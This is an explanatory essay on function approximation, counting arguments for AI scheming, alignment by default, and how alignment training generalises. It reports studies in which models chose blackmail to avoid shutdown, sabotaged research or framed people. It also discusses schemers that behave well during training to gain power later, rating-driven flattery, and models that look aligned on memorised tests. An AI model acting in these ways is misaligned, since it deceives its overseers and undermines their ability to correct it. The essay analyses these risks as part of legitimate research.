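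They treat the two differently because they hold that mathematics cannot model the brain as a whole. This is a strong objection to simulating a brain from the laws of physics, because nobody could measure the state of its roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles. But a machine can do a task without modeling the brain that usually does it, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies.

The paper also predicts that machines will be unable to cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows $10^{60}$ sequences of 20 words, and a training set of 100 trillion words contains at most $10^{14}$ of them. Even if only a tiny share of the rest makes sense, language models constantly handle sentences that were not in their training data. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered gave correct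 answers for nearly all of the 70% of pairs left out of its training data.

Experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also count against a more demanding reading, that machines cannot solve new problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they asked AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it in runs of about 30 minutes on one processor, and used the scores to improve it. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

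Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these agents had a fixed target and quick, objective scores, unlike a diplomat or a parent. The experiment does not show how well AI would do over years in a changing environment. But a method that beats the experts' and also works on unfamiliar tests is not a stored answer, so novelty alone cannot be the obstacle. AI systems have also acted outside controlled tests, sometimes in unwelcome ways. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits that Claude and other AIs directed at real people and systems.

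Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise benchmarks. They cite an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming. Of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws, and several companies' models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Memorised solutions raise scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowered them. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test designed to limit memorisation, leading models scored about 23% at its release, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of this gap reflects difficulty, and that broken benchmarks are not evidence that general intelligence is impossible.

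### Is it only function approximation?

Other writers use function approximation to play down some AI safety researchers' worry that training could produce an "inner" agent, a network that pursues goals of its own. Davis (2024), in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, tries to make this worry look less natural by avoiding words like "neural network" and "training", which suggest a brain or an animal. Gradient descent adjusts a curve until it fits some examples, and a fitted curve does not normally contain a copy of the criterion used to fit it. Davis therefore argues that we should not expect to find the loss function inside a network as its goal.

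The house data make the point clearly. The straight line with the smallest squared error for the six sales is roughly

$$\text{price}=29+2.2\times\text{size}.$$

Minimizing squared error produced these two numbers, but the line itself does not aim at small errors. The same loss would have produced a different line from different sales, so the loss implies nothing definite without the data.

Davis also explains how a network can be part of a system with a goal. An older method for learning games uses a table that holds a value $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$, which estimates the future score after taking that action. The program usually takes the action with the highest value and corrects the table as results come in. A table is useless for Pong, because the exact position and speed of the ball almost never recur. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a network that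 gives similar values to similar states. The resulting system plays to win, but the network only supplies the estimates, and people wrote the part that picks the best action.

Davis therefore expects dangerous agents to come from people who deliberately build agents with networks as components. Suppose a system acts in the real world by choosing whatever action its network predicts will put the most money in a bank account. It will steal if the network predicts that theft will bring in the most money. The network has generalised exactly as intended, and the fault lies with the people who chose that target function. This usefully corrects accounts in which all the danger comes from networks that don't turn out as their makers expected.

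The weak step is the word "only", because universal approximation concerns which outputs go with which inputs and puts no limit on how the network computes them. The network described in an earlier section is a function approximator, but it also carries out a search, repeatedly comparing alternatives to find the shortest route between two towns. One reply to Davis makes the same point about chess, where looking ahead helps so much that a network trained to choose good moves might well learn to do it internally. Davis concedes that functions are general enough to include agents, and only doubts that training will produce them by accident.

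An internal search need not lead to the schemes people fear, either. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for operations and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit, according to a classifier trained on past cases. As the system considers more plans, they expect it to find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating, rather than to start blackmailing administrators. The hospital would be useless and patients could die, but the system would not have pursued its "goal" in any clever way.

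We can often study what a network does on new inputs without deciding whether it has a goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right, and it did not go for the coin when the researchers put it elsewhere. "Go right" and "get the coin" are different functions that agree on all the training levels. Both have equally low training loss, so which one the program learns depends on the training method's inductive bias.

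Another reply to Davis notes that we lack a measure of simplicity that predicts which functions networks will learn. Networks can predict the shapes of proteins, a problem scientists had worked on for decades, but they fail at noisy versions of parity that a tiny circuit computes. A theory that cannot predict this difference also cannot predict how a powerful model will act in an unfamiliar situation, whether we call the model an agent or a curve.

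### Most functions that fit would be misaligned

Many functions fit any set of training examples, but only a small share of them do what people want on new inputs. Training picks one of the functions that fit, so it will probably pick a bad one. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming discusses a version of this counting argument about goals. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate an AI to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well for its own sake needs one of a few specific goals. There seem to be more schemers than honest models that pass training, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

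Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that networks cannot learn anything. Their example is adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A training set in one study had 992 problems, which leaves

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

functions that answer all of them correctly. Fewer than one in $10^{184{,}000{,}000}$ of these also get more than half of the other problems right. If training picked at random among the functions that fit, it would never produce a network that can add. Yet networks do learn to add.

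A network can fit its training data and still fail on new data, and such networks are not hard to reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of examples, and the networks' weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds. In one plot that Belrose and Pope reproduce, the ordinarily trained network has 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while all the bad networks around it are below 53%.

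Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to favour one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. When an equilateral triangle is inscribed in a circle, the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. There is no right answer unless we know how the chord is drawn. Similarly, counting goals, functions or weight settings can give different results.

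Defenders of counting, who include Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and John Wentworth, answer that nobody should count functions equally. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a network's inductive bias gives to a function $f$ before it meets the data. Then

$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{fits the data})=\frac{\sum_{\text{misaligned }f\text{ that fit}}P(f)}{\sum_{\text{all }f\text{ that fit}}P(f)}.$$

Simple functions correspond to more weight settings, so they have a higher $P(f)$. When functions are weighted by $P(f)$, the formula correctly predicts that networks learn to add. It can still give a high probability of misalignment if misaligned functions are simple too.

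This answer saves the argument from the parody but removes most of its appeal. One critic in the same discussion asked what the counting adds if the weights determine the conclusion. The argument now rests on a premise about the inductive bias of networks, which needs evidence, rather than one about the number of bad goals, which anyone can accept. The coin game provides a little evidence about that bias. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in only a couple of percent of the training levels, the program learned to go for the coin rather than follow one of the countless odd rules that would also have fitted those levels.

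A defender can reply that the program in the coin game did not understand that it was in training. A model that did understand this, and could plan, would have a reason to give the right answers whatever its goal was. More data of the same kind would then not distinguish between these goals, because they would all lead to the same behaviour in training. This seems to be the real point of disagreement. Success on ordinary test data is strong evidence against functions that go wrong often, but weak evidence against those that go wrong rarely. If a model behaves badly in one situation in a million, it has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 random tests.

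Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1% or less. The failure of equal counting does not support so low a number, because a bad argument for a conclusion is not evidence against it. But they also argue that networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. They also think that long chains of reasoning are hard to fit into a network, which works more like a collection of shallow ones. This second reason has weakened since 2024, because Lindsey reports that newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more of their reasoning internally.

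Other critics say that engineers had to invent ways to avoid overfitting and have not yet invented ways to avoid scheming. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues weaken the first point, since their networks generalised well even without the usual safeguards against overfitting. The second point is fair, because evidence that training tends to find functions that predict labels well is only indirect evidence about the motives of a model that plans.

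If counting possibilities were enough to show what AI will learn, it would show both that AI will deceive us in conversation and that AI cannot learn to hold one. *Counting Arguments and AI* describes a 2024 argument by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, partly because a 15-minute conversation has about $10^{270}$ possible situations. It responds that the problems people care about are not random and resemble one another, so methods that work on one often work on others.

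The 2026 post on counting takes a middle position and gives such arguments some weight. A commenter had argued that only a vanishing share of the weight settings that make an enormous network superintelligent would also make it friendly. The author replied with an analogy from biology. Almost none of the DNA strings that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet clever animals with legs are common because evolution selects for legs. We do not know how hard it is to build a training process that selects as reliably for not harming people, and we cannot find out by counting possible networks.

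### A network that knows human values

Some people also find hope in universality. Human values, however complicated, show up in what people say and choose, so a network can represent them. Learning them would help a model predict human behaviour. Perhaps ordinary training will then produce a system that acts on them. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, works out this possibility in detail and gives it about a 10% chance.

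Wentworth's argument relies on more than representability. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values in the same sense as the people do, but nobody could point to the values in it, which is necessary for building a system that acts on them. The same is true of trees in a forest simulated this way. Yet trained networks often have a unit, or a simple combination of units, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps what matters at a distance and drops details such as the position of each molecule. A network with limited capacity has to use such summaries. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction will represent human values in a similarly simple way.

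The next step is much less certain, with a chance of only 10% to 20%, because a model that can predict people's values need not act on them. Suppose an assistant is considering two replies to someone with a bad business plan:

| Reply | Actual value to the person | Rating the person will give |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 8 | 3 |
| Praises the plan | 2 | 5 |

A model that knows all four numbers understands the person very well. It may choose the first reply because that reply is more valuable, or the second because its rating is higher. Training that rewards high ratings favours the second, and better knowledge of people then makes the model better at flattery.

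Wentworth sees a possible way out if the training data are good enough to point to human values but too noisy for a model to learn how people produced the ratings. Suppose people compare pairs of replies, and 95% of their choices match their real values. If the other 5% are random errors, a model that follows people's values matches 95% of the choices, and no other model can reliably do better. But if the errors are systematic, for instance because praise sways people, a model that predicts the raters' choices, including their mistakes, can match all of them. With enough data, training will favour that model. Wentworth admits that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

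Together, Wentworth's two estimates give between 7% and 14%. They are one person's judgements from 2020, and the first now looks easier to defend than the second. Current language models can describe in detail what people would approve of, so it matters more whether training makes them act accordingly and whether that behaviour carries over to new situations.

### How alignment training generalises

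*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on older Claude models. The main test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. In one case, a model that was about to be shut down had found out about an engineer's affair. Models that chose blackmail often noted in their reasoning that it could count as blackmail, and went ahead even though they could evidently predict what people would object to.

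The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it still misbehaved, on average, in the three kinds of dilemma.

| Examples added in training | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with ethical reasons as well | 30 million | about 3% |
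| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row shows an AI turning down a temptation very similar to those in the test, but the effect was small. For the third row, the team gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect rules, and then removed these instructions before training. The behaviour was equally good in both sets, but the new answers explained more of the ethical thinking behind it.

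The last row is the most informative about generalisation because its examples differ most from the test. In them, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice in a chat. Even so, training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step misbehaviour was 19%.

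Training on near copies of a test can also make a model look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This resembles a network that has memorised answers, but here the memorised answers make the problem harder for researchers to notice.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can describe what Claude is supposed to value without fully answering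 as Claude.

These results make the hopeful argument more plausible than representability alone could. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments used small and medium-sized models from one company, that the tests covered a limited set of situations, and that nobody fully understands why the documents work better than chats with the same content. A model with a strong incentive to cheat in other parts of its training might still learn to cheat.

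In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which one method carried over and another did not, but it suggests that such successes are not yet routine, even at the company that reported them. Chen and colleagues' agents did find training methods that carried over to new tests, for failures that public benchmarks already measure. Selecting methods this way requires a test for the failure, so it cannot be done for failures that no one has thought to test.

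Someone can accept all this evidence and still be worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who also worked on the May study, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. Wentworth had earlier warned that developers who keep whichever models seem to behave well may select models that are good at appearing to behave well, and that even if alignment by default worked, developers would have no sure way to tell.
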